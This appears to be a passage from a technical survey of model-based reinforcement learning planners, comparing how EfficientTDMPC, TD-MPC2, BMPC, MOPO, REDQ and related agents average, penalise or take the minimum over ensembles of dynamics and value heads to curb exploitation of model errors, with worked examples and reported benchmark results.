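In *EfficientTDMPC*, the master's thesis on this agent, Evers (2026) suggests why the training might help even apart from planning. The reward and value heads must predict accurately under several kinds of dynamics error, and the encoder must produce latents that suit several dynamics heads at once. Evers calls this interpretation informal.

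At planning time, the planner maximises the mean of the eight return estimates Ĝ(i, j). They remove less error than eight independent ones would, because every dynamics head appears in two of them and every value head in four. Suppose the error of Ĝ(i, j) is d_i + v_j, one part from each head, with all the parts independent. The variance of the mean is then

σ_d²/4 + σ_v²/2.

If the dynamics heads and value heads contribute equally to the variance, averaging reduces the typical error to 61% of a single estimate's, compared with 35% for eight independent estimates. If nearly all the error comes from the value heads, averaging reduces it only to 71%, and adding more dynamics heads would not reduce it further.

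### Averaging over rollout depths

EfficientTDMPC also averages over where the rollout stops. Let Ĝ_h be the return estimate that uses the first h actions of a plan and then adds the value predicted at that point. The usual objective is Ĝ_H, the estimate at the full horizon. EfficientTDMPC plans six steps ahead when it acts and maximises

Ĝ_avg = (1/H) Σ_{h=1}^{H} Ĝ_h.

Collecting the terms shows what this does to the score:

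Ĝ_avg = Σ_{u=0}^{H−1} ((H − u)/H) γ^u R(z_u, a_u) + (1/H) Σ_{h=1}^{H} γ^h V(z_h).

With H = 6, the first reward keeps its full weight and the sixth gets one sixth. The weight that was on the last value prediction is split across six predictions, so an error in one latent's value moves the score by only about a sixth as much. The shorter-horizon terms also rely less on long rollouts, in which dynamics errors compound.

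EfficientTDMPC's averaging resembles STEVE's, but the terms it averages estimate different quantities from one another. STEVE's rollouts follow the policy network, so every rollout length estimates the same quantity, the value of following that policy. EfficientTDMPC's rollouts follow a plan, so Ĝ_2 estimates the return from two planned actions followed by the policy network, while Ĝ_6 estimates the return from six planned actions and then the policy network. If the policy network would let a robot fall after the second step and the plan would keep it upright, Ĝ_2 should be low and Ĝ_6 high, and both can be correct. With perfect networks, the return of the best plan cannot decrease as the planner controls more of the actions.

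Averaging the depths therefore changes what the planner looks for, besides reducing noise. Consider two three-step plans with no rewards along the way and no discounting:

| | Value after 1 step | Value after 2 steps | Value after 3 steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan C | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Plan D | 4 | 6 | 13 | 7.7 |

The usual objective picks plan D and the depth average picks plan C. Choosing C avoids a bad plan if the 13 is an error, but if the 13 is right, it rejects the better plan because that plan's benefit comes only at the end. Evers and colleagues describe the averaged objective as favouring plans whose early parts remain valuable if the policy network takes over. The drawback should be smaller in agents descended from BMPC, whose policy network imitates the planner, than in TD-MPC2, where the policy network and planner can behave very differently.

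Evers argues that a fixed average is not ideal, because a deeper rollout raises both the return the planner can reach and the uncertainty of the estimate. The thesis proposes choosing the depth weights separately for each candidate plan. So far the evidence comes from a single state of the Reacher Hard task, where the weights moved from short to long depths as the search progressed.

### Testing whether the mean is harder to exploit

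The most direct test of averaging checks whether plans the planner scores highly also do well in the simulator. Evers and colleagues loaded partly trained agents and planned from 512 stored states on each of four tasks. The agents had trained for 50,000 environment steps on Reacher Hard, Quadruped Walk and Dog Stand, and for 300,000 on Humanoid Walk.

From each state they ran the planner twice, once to maximise the estimate of one dynamics head paired with one value head, and once to maximise the mean of all eight estimates. Both runs used a small search of 64 samples over six rounds. They then scored each resulting plan in three ways:

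- with the single pair of heads
- with the mean of the eight estimates
- by executing the three planned actions in the simulator and adding the learned value of the state reached.

They also scored the policy network's own action in these three ways and reported how much higher each plan scored, scaled up from three steps to a 500-step episode.

Plans that maximised the single pair's estimate were far better than the policy network's action by that estimate. In the simulator their advantage was much smaller, and they were often worse than the policy network's action. Plans that maximised the mean had a smaller estimated advantage, which was closer to the advantage measured in the simulator. This is the pattern we would expect if the planner exploited errors specific to one pair of heads and averaging removed most of those errors.

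The simulator score uses real rewards and latents for three steps but still ends with a learned value, so it is not a true return. When γ is close to 1, that value can supply nearly all of the estimate. If both value heads overrate a state, the simulator score will be too high as well, so the experiment exposes errors in the dynamics and reward predictions much better than errors in the value heads. It also changes the number of dynamics heads and the number of value heads together, so it can't show which of the two averages protects the planner. Comparing a model with one dynamics head and two value heads to a model with four dynamics heads and one value head would help separate the two effects, and running full episodes in the simulator would remove the learned value from the score.

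### Effects on learning and cost

Evers and colleagues also measured how much faster the agent learns, using the area under the learning curve, which increases with both early progress and final return. They did this on Quadruped Walk, Reacher Hard, Dog Stand, Humanoid Walk and HumanoidBench's Walk. In one ablation they added only the dynamics heads to BMPC. In another they added all the changes one at a time, starting with the practical ones, then the depth average and finally four dynamics heads.

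| Agent | Area under the curve, relative to BMPC |
|---|---|
| BMPC with 2 dynamics heads | +10% |
| BMPC with 4 dynamics heads | +22% |
| BMPC with 8 dynamics heads | +33% |
| BMPC with all the changes | +56% |

The practical changes include the longer horizon, a reanalyze step that uses less compute, and adding each transition to the replay buffer immediately instead of at the end of the episode. The 56% therefore does not measure the effect of averaging alone.

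Each doubling of the dynamics heads added 10 to 12 percentage points. The variance formula predicts a smaller benefit from each doubling, so the steady gains may come partly from training with several dynamics heads. But return need not rise in proportion to the fall in error, and the ablation does not isolate the cause because the extra heads are used in training, value targets and planning at the same time. An agent that trains with eight dynamics heads but plans with one would show how much of the gain comes from planning.

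In the main experiments of the thesis, on four tasks with six runs each, neither the dynamics heads nor the depth average clearly beat BMPC on its own. In an appendix added later, Evers compares areas under the learning curve instead of the curves themselves, and reports significant gains from the dynamics heads, which grow with the number of heads, and weakly significant gains from the depth average. The evidence is therefore stronger for the ensemble, but both results come from a handful of tasks.

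Evers and colleagues report that EfficientTDMPC reached BMPC's final performance with 57% fewer environment steps across all 28 DMControl tasks and 14 HumanoidBench tasks. On tasks that can end early, including many in HumanoidBench, the agent also used pessimistic reanalyze, a penalty for uncertain plans, so the DMControl gains are better evidence that averaging helps.

The size of the HumanoidBench gain also depends heavily on one task. Across 13 HumanoidBench tasks in the thesis, EfficientTDMPC's average area under the curve was 85% above BMPC's. Without the Run task, where EfficientTDMPC's final return was 787 and BMPC's was 116, the lead shrinks to about 41%. BMPC finished ahead on Stair (316 to 193) and Reach (4,052 to 1,978).

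The extra heads increase the computation needed for each decision. With 512 samples, six search rounds, six steps and four dynamics heads, the acting planner makes 73,728 dynamics predictions per decision, eight times as many as BMPC. Evers and colleagues compensated by cutting the samples in reanalyze from 512 to 64, which slightly improved results on HumanoidBench and slightly lowered them on DMControl. Training took 47 minutes per 100,000 decisions on one Nvidia A100 GPU, compared with 45 for BMPC.

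Although the times are close, Evers notes that the agent still does more computation than BMPC, mainly when acting. Evers suggests two possible reasons for the similar times: the thesis code may be better optimised, and BMPC may have left some of the A100's capacity unused. On a smaller processor, such as one on board a robot, the additional predictions could take more time.

### A median over members and weights over horizons

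A single extreme head can still move a mean. If the first head in the running example estimated plan B's return at 300 instead of 140, the mean would rise from 106 to 138, while the median would stay at 105. *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) uses the median to build value targets. Its agent, GTP, draws candidate action sequences from a diffusion model, refines them in a search, and scores each one with an ensemble of dynamics models. For the best sequence, GTP takes the ensemble's median return at every horizon, then combines these medians with weights based on the inverse of the ensemble's variance, as STEVE does. When it acts, GTP uses the ensemble's highest estimate instead of the median, to encourage exploration.

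GTP adds a step to STEVE's weighting by passing the inverse variances through a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. The softmax makes the weights depend on the scale of the rewards. For variances of 0.5 and 1, it gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the rewards were 10 times larger, the variances would be 50 and 100, and the weights would be almost equal. STEVE's formula gives 0.67 and 0.33 in both cases.

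GTP also differs from STEVE in that its rollouts follow the planner's best sequence, so its horizons, like EfficientTDMPC's depths, estimate different quantities. Weights based on variance alone favour the horizons on which the ensemble agrees, usually the short ones, and do not account for the higher return that a longer plan might achieve. Evers raises this objection to using minimum-variance weights as a planning objective, and it also applies to GTP's value targets to the extent that the planner outperforms the policy implied by the value network.

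In ablations on Walker2d, the full agent reached a return of 5,546, compared with 3,567 without the conservative aggregation in the value targets and 1,998 with a single dynamics model. The drop to 1,998 is larger than the benefit of the median alone, because removing the ensemble also removes the variance weights and the exploration that depends on disagreement.

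## Subtracting the spread of the value heads from the planner's score

The pessimistic objective adds a deduction for disagreement to the averaging. It scores a plan by the mean of the heads' return estimates minus λ times their spread:

J = mean(Ĝ_1, …, Ĝ_N) − λ · std(Ĝ_1, …, Ĝ_N).

The coefficient λ is the number of points of estimated return the planner will give up to reduce disagreement by one point. With λ = 0, J is the neutral objective.

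In the example with five heads, plans A and B score equally when 100 − 1.4λ = 106 − 23.5λ, which gives λ ≈ 0.27. Above that value the planner switches from B to A:

| λ | Score of plan A | Score of plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 106 | B |
| 0.1 | 99.9 | 103.6 | B |
| 0.5 | 99.3 | 94.2 | A |
| 1 | 98.6 | 82.5 | A |
| 20 | 71.7 | −364.8 | A |

At λ = 20, the mean hardly affects the ranking. A third plan with a mean of 80 and a spread of 0.3 would score 74 and beat plan A, although the heads' estimates consistently put A about 20 points higher.

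The penalty can help where averaging fails. In the earlier choice between familiar plans worth 100 and unfamiliar plans worth 90, the planner still chose an unfamiliar plan when it averaged eight heads whose errors had a correlation of 0.5. The typical spread is about 6.4 for an unfamiliar plan and 0.6 for a familiar one. At λ = 2, the best familiar and best unfamiliar plans both score about 101, and at λ = 3, the best familiar plan leads by about 4 points.

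This λ is large because the spread measures only the part of the error that differs between heads, and the penalty also has to cover the part they share. That works here because the shared error is large wherever the individual errors are large. If all the heads overestimate a plan's value by the same amount, the spread is zero and no λ corrects the score.

A search over many plans also finds some on which the heads agree by chance. In the earlier search over 512 plans like B, scoring by the mean of five heads overestimated the winning plan by about 32 points. The penalty reduces this overestimate, an example of the optimizer's curse, to 18 points at λ = 1, 9 at λ = 2 and 3 at λ = 3.

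### From disagreement about states to disagreement about returns

Penalties of this kind come from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and cannot try anything out. No new experience will correct an overrated action there. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train a policy inside a learned dynamics model and lower the reward at every imagined step:

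r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λU(s, a),

where U(s, a) is an upper bound on the model's error about the next state. They prove that a policy's return under r̃ in the model never exceeds its true return, provided that λ is large enough to convert an error about the next state into an error in value. The required λ can be very large. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, γ is 0.99 and U measures error on a scale from 0 to 1, the proof needs λ = 99, so a model error of 1% cancels almost a full step's reward.

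In practice Yu and colleagues have no such bound, so they use a heuristic. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), each network in an ensemble predicts a standard deviation for the next state, and U is the largest of these. These standard deviations estimate how random the outcome is, so MOPO can penalise an unpredictable action even where data are plentiful.

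*MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) measures disagreement as the largest distance between any two models' predictions of the next state. If this distance exceeds a threshold, the imagined rollout moves to a permanent state with a low reward. Yu and colleagues point out that their softer penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states. Kidambi and colleagues also bound the loss in return relative to the best policy. With unlimited data, the bound depends on how soon the best policy would enter unknown states. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, it is about 73 points if this happens at step 100 and about 1 point if it happens at step 500. *MOBODY* (2025), another offline method, combines the soft penalty with disagreement. It trains seven models, takes the standard deviation of their predictions for each state dimension, and subtracts a multiple of the largest of these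 deviations from the reward.

All three methods compare quantities with different units. A robot's state mixes joint angles, velocities and positions, and *MOBODY*'s maximum treats a spread of 2 radians per second like a spread of 2 metres. The coefficient that converts this spread into reward cannot suit every dimension equally well. The conversion is even harder in a latent space, because the scale of a latent has no physical meaning. Models may also disagree about things that don't affect the task.

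The spread of the value heads needs no conversion because it is already in units of return. A λ of 1 subtracts one unit of return for each unit of spread in any latent space, and disagreement about a detail that does not affect future reward is not penalized. Multiplying every reward by 10 also multiplies the mean and the spread by 10, so the ranking of plans stays the same.

The drawback is that the spread of the value heads reflects errors in the dynamics model only indirectly. If a single dynamics model wrongly predicts that a robot lands on its feet, five value heads may all give the familiar upright latent a similarly high value. An agent such as EfficientTDMPC, whose return estimates come from several dynamics heads, can detect that error if those heads predict different landings.

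### The penalty in a latent planner

Feng, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World*, added the penalty to TD-MPC. They wanted to train a robot on recorded data and then improve it with at most 20 further trials. TD-MPC's planner failed in this setting because it queried the networks on states and actions that the recordings did not contain.

Their agent has five Q-heads and a single dynamics model, and it plans five steps ahead. Let d_u be the standard deviation of the five heads' values for the latent z_u and action a_u. The planner maximises

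Σ_{u=0}^{H−1} γ^u [R(z_u, a_u) − λd_u] + γ^H [Q(z_H, a_H) − λd_H].

The penalty applies at every step and at the end. A plan that passes through an unfamiliar region is penalized even if its last latent looks familiar, which makes sense because the predicted rewards and latents are also unreliable in that region. The Q-heads thus detect unfamiliar inputs for the whole model. Feng and colleagues accept that an ensemble of every component might measure uncertainty better, but they chose value heads because these need little enough computation to run on a real robot.

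Applying the penalty six times also changes the meaning of λ. If the spread is the same at all six points and γ = 0.99, the total deduction is 5.85λ times the spread. Plan B would then lose 138 points at λ = 1, and the planner would switch from B to A at a λ of about 0.05 instead of 0.27. Values of λ from different papers are therefore comparable only if the horizon and the placement of the penalty match.

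The value term Q in this formula is the minimum of two heads chosen at random, not the mean of all the heads, so it already mildly penalises disagreement. In the running example, seven of the ten possible pairs favour plan A even when λ = 0.

The penalty plays no part in training, so an engineer can change λ on a trained agent without retraining it, whereas in MOPO changing λ requires training a new policy. The penalty also shrinks as the agent gathers data, because the heads' predictions converge for the states it visits.

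Feng and colleagues tested the agent on nine simulated combinations of task and dataset, with five random seeds each. Scores are success rates for the robot-arm tasks and normalised returns or success rates for the others:

| Agent | After offline training | After online finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC, online only | – | 17.4 |
| TD-MPC, online, with the recordings in its buffer | – | 48.3 |
| TD-MPC, pretrained on the recordings | 11.8 | 55.1 |
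| IQL, an offline method without a planner | 37.7 | 48.7 |
| Feng and colleagues' agent | 46.0 | 84.7 |

Three locomotion combinations out of the nine account for about 95% of the difference in the final averages. Two are datasets for a one-legged hopper and one is for a walking quadruped. Plain pretrained TD-MPC ends at 11.0, 13.7 and 1.2 on them, and the new agent at 100.7, 93.5 and 85.8. On the other six, which are robot-arm and maze tasks, the new agent's final average is 80.3 and plain TD-MPC's is 78.3, with plain TD-MPC scoring higher on three of them. The new agent's advantage on these six tasks is larger before finetuning, when it averages 35.5 and plain TD-MPC averages 12.2.

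On a real robot arm, the agent learned three tasks from 120 to 216 recorded attempts, using camera images. After 20 online trials, it picked up an object in 50% of tests, compared with 28% for pretrained TD-MPC. The success rates were 89% and 78% on a reaching task, and 78% and 61% on putting a pot in a sink. TD-MPC without the recordings never succeeded.

They also changed the tasks between the recordings and the online trials. When they added unfamiliar objects to the picking scene, success rose from 22% to 56% after 10 trials and to 67% after 20. When they changed the colour and shape of the target object, success stayed at 0%, probably because the agent never earned a reward to learn from. Each figure comes from 18 test attempts and two seeds, so 22% is 4 successes and 67% is 12. They report no baseline for these altered tasks on the real robot, so the rise from 22% to 67% is evidence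 that the whole procedure adapts quickly but doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

### How much the penalty itself contributes

Feng and colleagues made four changes to TD-MPC at once:

- A separate network V(z) supplies the value targets, and it learns only from actions in the data, so the targets never depend on an invented action. The policy network learns by weighted imitation of recorded actions.
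- The agent has five value heads instead of two.
- The planner subtracts the penalty.
- Every training batch draws half its data from the recordings and half from the new trials.

In an ablation on the two hopper datasets and two maze datasets, they removed these changes one at a time. Removing the penalty, the value-learning change, or the extra heads lowered performance both before and after finetuning. Balanced batches mainly sped up finetuning. They report learning curves but no table of final scores, so the ablation is better evidence that the penalty helps than of how much it helps. It also leaves out the robot-arm tasks.

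They then varied λ. A positive λ beat λ = 0 almost everywhere, but λ = 20 sometimes hurt learning during the online phase. One plausible cause is that a planner that avoids every uncertain action collects no data about those actions, so the heads keep disagreeing about them. The offline phase doesn't have this problem, since the agent collects no data anyway.

The best value also depended on the task. Feng and colleagues used λ = 1 for the robot arm and the quadruped, 3 for the mazes and 20 for the hopper. The hopper's value harmed some other tasks, and the hopper datasets supply much of their headline gain. They note that the best λ can also differ between the offline and online phases, although they kept it fixed. The penalty requires no retraining, but needing a different λ for each task makes it less convenient, because someone has to try the values on the robot.

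Other ways of limiting the planner may work about as well. In *IQL-TD-MPC*, Chitnis, Xu and colleagues (2023) combine TD-MPC with nearly the same offline value learning, without a penalty. They found the planner still exploited the networks' errors, so they removed its iterative refinement. Their planner only scores sequences that the policy network proposes and picks among the best.

Both papers report offline results on the same two datasets from a medium-sized maze:

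| Agent | Medium maze, "play" data | Medium maze, "diverse" data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain TD-MPC, tested by Chitnis and colleagues | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Restricted search, Chitnis and colleagues | 88.8 | 40.3 | 64.6 |
| Penalised search, Feng and colleagues | 58.0 | 75.0 | 66.5 |

The averages are nearly equal, though the implementations differ and the result of 40.3 has a standard deviation of 34. Restricting the search removes the need to choose λ, but the planner then cannot find any sequence that the policy network would not propose.

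*Acting in the Face of Uncertainty* (van Wolfswinkel, 2024), a bachelor's thesis, separates the effect of the penalty from that of the ensemble more cleanly in a small experiment. The agent has no value head and plans with tree search in a simplified version of the video game Breakout. It rolls five networks forward, averages their predicted rewards, and subtracts a multiple of the spread. With the best multiple, 0.5, the score rose from 6.28 for a single network to 10.59. Without the penalty, the ensemble did not beat the single network, so the gain came from subtracting the spread rather than averaging. Too large a multiple reduced the score to 0. The evidence is limited to one game and three seeds, and the higher score has a standard error of 1.58.

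### A penalty that scales with the value

Hansen and colleagues wanted one coefficient for many tasks. In an appendix on TD-MPC2, they train a single agent on 545 million recorded transitions from 80 tasks, some from DeepMind Control and some from Meta-World. Value predictions vary widely between such tasks, so they judged it infeasible to use one λ. Their solution replaces the spread at each step with

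c · mean(Q_1, …, Q_N) · std(Q_1, …, Q_N),

where c is the same for every task. The planner subtracts this amount at each of the three planned steps and again at the end, without discounting.

They applied the penalty at test time to an agent with 19 million parameters and five value heads:

| Coefficient c | Normalised score over 80 tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 56.54 |
| 0.001 | 58.14 |
| 0.01 | 62.01 |
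| 0.1 | 44.13 |

Setting c = 0.01 raises the score by 5.5 points, about half of what they gained by enlarging the agent from 19 to 48 million parameters, and it requires no extra training. But a coefficient ten times larger lowers the score by 12 points. They tried only three positive values of c, report one score for each, and don't use the penalty in any other experiment.

Multiplying by the mean makes the effective λ equal to c times the predicted value. With c = 0.01, a state worth 10 gets λ = 0.1, a state worth 100 gets λ = 1 and a state worth 1,000 gets λ = 10. The penalty therefore grows with the square of the reward scale, while the return estimate grows only in proportion to it. The ordinary penalty with a fixed λ does not have this problem. The table compares the two on plans A and B, charging each penalty once:

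| All rewards multiplied by | Fixed λ = 1: plan A | Fixed λ = 1: plan B | Scaled, c = 0.01: plan A | Scaled, c = 0.01: plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 8.2 | 9.99 | 10.35 |
| 1 | 98.6 | 82.5 | 98.6 | 81.0 |
| 10 | 986 | 825 | 859 | −1,435 |

Plan A always scores higher under the fixed penalty. Under the scaled penalty, plan B scores higher when rewards are small, but when rewards are large the penalty is more than twice plan B's estimated return. The choice of plan therefore depends on the reward units, which should not affect which plan is best. Scaling by the mean may still help, for instance if the high-value tasks in the 80-task dataset need a stronger λ. Hansen and colleagues do not compare this scaling with a fixed λ, so the gain at c = 0.01 could come from subtracting the spread alone.

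With large values the scaled penalty can even reverse the planner's preferences. Suppose the value m and the spread d stay roughly constant along a three-step plan. The return estimate is then about m, the four penalties add up to 4cmd, and the score is about

m(1 − 4cd).

With c = 0.01, the bracket is negative once the spread exceeds 25. Among equally uncertain plans, the planner then prefers the one with the lowest value. A spread of 25 would be a severe disagreement in a task with values around 50, but it is only 5% of values around 500, and well-trained heads could easily reach that.

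If the mean is negative, the penalty becomes a bonus. Suppose plan A has a mean of −100 and plan B a mean of −106, with the same spreads as before. Subtracting c · mean · std with c = 0.01 adds 1.4 points to plan A and 25 points to plan B. Their scores become −98.6 and −81, so the planner chooses plan B, which has a lower mean and a much larger spread. The same reversal would happen in Gym's Pendulum, where rewards are never positive.

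The benchmarks Hansen and colleagues use have no negative rewards, so the fault would rarely show there. Using the absolute value of the mean would correct the sign but not the dependence on reward scale. A fixed λ, or one divided by a running estimate of the typical spread, would avoid both problems, although a fixed λ might still need tuning for each task.

### The scaled penalty in gradient-based planning

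Spieler and Behnke's agent, Dream-MPC, uses the scaled penalty with c = 0.01 for all tasks. Its planner replaces MPPI's hundreds of samples with five action sequences from the policy network. It mixes a tenth of the previous decision's plan into each sequence, improves each with one step of gradient ascent on the penalised score, and executes the first action of the highest-scoring one. This takes only 15 model evaluations per decision.

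In MPPI the penalty only changes the ranking of samples. In Dream-MPC it also changes the direction in which the actions move. The gradient of the penalty at a step with value m and spread d is

−c(d∇m + m∇d).

The ∇d term moves the actions towards agreement between the heads. The ∇m term moves them towards lower value, more strongly where the heads disagree, and partly cancels the gradient towards higher return.

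Across 24 tasks from DeepMind Control, HumanoidBench and Meta-World, Dream-MPC's mean normalised score was 20.5% above BMPC's when both used the same trained BMPC networks. The penalty explains little of this. Spieler and Behnke removed it on four tasks, with three seeds:

| Task | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot Swingup | 596 ± 50 | 583 ± 58 |
| Humanoid Run | 531 ± 38 | 524 ± 39 |
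| Button Press (success rate) | 0.67 ± 0.47 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Reach (HumanoidBench) | 4,348 ± 215 | 4,239 ± 232 |

The three small gains are well within the variation between seeds, and on Button Press the agent did better without the penalty. Spieler and Behnke attribute the small benefit to BMPC's accurate values, which leave less for a penalty to correct. They report that the penalty helps more when Dream-MPC collects its own training data with TD-MPC2's networks, and that the choice of coefficient matters little in that setting. Both results come from learning curves over three seeds.

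They also added the same penalty to the ordinary MPPI planners of finished TD-MPC2 and BMPC agents, which tests the penalty apart from gradient ascent. The table gives their averages over eight tasks per benchmark, with HumanoidBench also split into its Reach task and the other seven:

| Benchmark | TD-MPC2 | TD-MPC2 with penalty | BMPC | BMPC with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control | 657 | 652 | 711 | 712 |
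| Meta-World (success rate) | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| HumanoidBench, all eight | 761 | 166 | 769 | 608 |
| HumanoidBench, Reach only | 5,037 | 399 | 4,125 | 2,279 |
| HumanoidBench, other seven | 150 | 133 | 289 | 370 |

Spieler and Behnke conclude that the penalty hurts TD-MPC2 on all three benchmarks, especially on high-dimensional problems, but most of the evidence comes from a single HumanoidBench task, Reach. The differences on DeepMind Control are negligible, and TD-MPC2's loss on Meta-World amounts to one of 24 trained agents failing where it had succeeded. On HumanoidBench, Reach accounts for nearly all of TD-MPC2's loss and more than all of BMPC's. BMPC improves by 28% on the other seven tasks, and about half of that improvement comes from one balancing task, where its return rises from 489 to 778.

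Reach is also the task on which the scaled penalty should be strongest. If TD-MPC2's return of 5,037 comes at a steady rate over 1,000 steps and γ is 0.99, the value of a typical state is about 500, and c = 0.01 gives an effective λ of about 5 at each step. On the other seven tasks, TD-MPC2's returns are at most 240, so the effective λ is at most about 0.24. A disagreement of 5% on Reach would be enough to reverse the planner's preference for higher values. That fits TD-MPC2's return of 399 with the penalty, which is far below the 1,558 that its policy network earns without planning.

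Dream-MPC's result on Reach is consistent with this explanation. Dream-MPC considers only five plans, all close to what the policy network proposes, so even a badly scaled penalty cannot make it choose a plan far from those proposals. MPPI can choose plans much further from them to reduce the penalty.

Reach may differ from the other tasks in some other way that makes pessimism harmful. Dividing its rewards by 20 before training would help settle this, because the scaled penalty would then be about as weak as on the other tasks, while a fixed λ would behave exactly as before. If TD-MPC2 kept its return of about 5,000 under the scaled penalty after that change, the harm would come from multiplying by the mean, not from penalising disagreement.

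## Taking the minimum over many value heads

The pessimistic objective needs a coefficient λ, whose best value can differ between tasks. An agent can avoid choosing λ by scoring each plan with the lowest estimate from its value heads. In the running example, the lowest of the five estimates is 98 for plan A and 70 for plan B, so the planner picks A even though B has the higher mean. The minimum is 2 points below the mean for A and 36 points below it for B, or 1.4 and 1.5 times their spreads. Taking the minimum therefore acts like a spread penalty whose strength depends on the number of heads.

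### How the number of heads sets the penalty

Suppose the N heads' estimates for a plan are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. For two heads,

min(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 + x_2)/2 − |x_1 − x_2|/2.

The average distance between two such draws is 2σ/√π, so the expected minimum is m − σ/√π, or about m − 0.56σ. For N heads it is m − c(N)σ. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, use the approximation

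c(N) ≈ Φ⁻¹((N − π/8)/(N − π/4 + 1)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The approximation is a little high for small ensembles (0.60 for two heads), so the second column below gives exact values.

| Heads | c(N): deduction in units of σ | Average deduction in units of the measured spread | Error of the winner among 512 plans like B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.00 | +43 |
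| 5 | 1.16 | 1.38 | +15 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.67 | about 0 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.94 | −13 |

The third column can be compared with λ. An agent can measure only the spread of its own heads, not σ, and in a small ensemble that spread is smaller than σ on average. With two heads, the minimum is exactly the mean minus one measured spread. With ten heads, taking the minimum is similar to using the pessimistic objective with λ ≈ 1.7.

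The last column repeats the earlier search over 512 plans like B, in which a single head overestimated the winner by about 70 points. With ten heads, the deduction almost exactly cancels the error from picking the best of 512. Both effects grow in proportion to σ, so the cancellation holds however noisy the heads are, but it depends on the number of plans and on how independent the errors are. When an agent evaluates a single action without searching, there is no such error to cancel, and a ten-head minimum is too low by the full 1.54σ.

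The penalty grows slowly with the number of heads. Going from ten heads to twenty adds 0.33σ, and a penalty of 3σ takes more than 400 heads. *UNIQ* (2026) approximates the penalty as roughly √(2 ln N) times σ, which is too high for small ensembles (it gives 2.15σ for ten heads). It also points out that the extra pessimism is uniform, since every plan's spread gets the same multiplier.

### What happens when the heads agree

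If the heads' errors have correlation ρ, the deduction shrinks to c(N)σ√(1 − ρ), because the minimum cannot remove the error that all heads share. At ρ = 0.9, the minimum over ten heads deducts only 0.49σ, less than with two independent heads. In the earlier choice between familiar plans worth 100 and unfamiliar plans worth 90, with ρ = 0.5, the ten-head minimum scores the best unfamiliar plan at about 102 and the best familiar plan at about 101. With twenty heads, the scores are about 99 and 101, so the planner correctly chooses the familiar plan.

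In *Preventing Value Function Collapse in Ensemble Q-Learning by Maximizing Representation Diversity*, Sheikh and Bölöni (2020) fitted two networks to a sine wave. The networks' outputs ended up 98% similar despite different sizes, starting weights, batch sizes and learning rates. They then trained an agent with a two-network minimum on a simple video game and compared the networks at four points in training. Returns were higher at the two points where the networks differed more. One agent on one game is weak evidence, but the mechanism is simple, because the minimum over identical heads equals the value from any one of them.

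An and colleagues found that the heads can also agree in their gradients. Near a recorded action, all heads give similar values. If the agent changes the action slightly in some direction, each head's value changes according to its own gradient. Where the gradients agree along that direction, the values stay close together, so taking the minimum barely lowers the estimate, however unfamiliar the new action is. They added a training term that pushes the gradients apart, which cut the number of heads they needed to about a tenth.

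The gradients of ten heads can differ from their average in at most nine independent directions. For the simulated dog's 114-number plans, that leaves at least 105 independent directions in which a small change to the plan moves all ten estimates by the same amount. If that shared change is wrong, neither the minimum nor a spread penalty detects it, and a planner that searches for high scores could exploit the error.

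### From two value networks to a random pair

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, introduced TD3, which has two value networks and no planner. Its value target is

y = r + γ min(Q_1(s′, a′), Q_2(s′, a′)),

where a′ is the policy network's action in the next state, with a little noise. An older method, Double Q-learning, lets each of two networks supply the other's targets. Fujimoto and colleagues found that this reduced overestimation but didn't eliminate it. The networks learn from the same data and from each other, so the second sometimes rates an action even higher than the first, whose estimate is already too high because the policy network maximises it. Taking the minimum caps the target at the first network's estimate.

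Taking the minimum can make value estimates too low. Fujimoto and colleagues considered this less harmful than overestimation because the policy network avoids underrated actions, so those errors spread less. They also noted that the minimum favours states whose values the networks estimate with little variance.

With more than two heads, however, underestimates can accumulate. If the minimum lowers the next state's value by one point in every one-step target, each lowered value feeds into the targets for earlier states, and with γ = 0.99 the learned values end up 99 points too low.

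*Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduces an agent called REDQ. It has ten value networks, but each update draws two of them at random and uses the lower value as the target for all ten. Chen and colleagues prove that, for independent errors with mean zero, the expected error of the target depends only on how many networks enter the minimum. Adding networks to the ensemble therefore reduces the variance of its average without making the target more pessimistic, whereas a minimum over the whole ensemble becomes more pessimistic as networks are added.

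In tests on Gym's Ant, taking the minimum over a random pair of networks worked best overall. When Chen and colleagues took the minimum over the whole ensemble, using more than three networks made the values so negative that learning became unstable. REDQ updates its networks 20 times per environment step, which may have made the accumulated underestimation worse.

An and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in offline learning, where the agent cannot correct an overestimated value by trying the action. They took the minimum over all heads and increased the number of heads, which beat the previous best method on many tasks. One dataset for the one-legged hopper needed 500 heads, for which c(N) is about 3.04.

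In TD-MPC2, Hansen and colleagues compute value targets with REDQ's rule, taking the minimum of two heads drawn at random from five. The planner also draws two heads at random but averages them, so it is neutral rather than pessimistic. Averaging two heads also reduces noise less than averaging all five. If the planner scores plans A and B with the same pair, averaging favours B for six of the ten possible pairs, favours A for three and gives a tie for one, whereas taking the minimum usually favours A.

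### The ten-head minimum in MRS.Q

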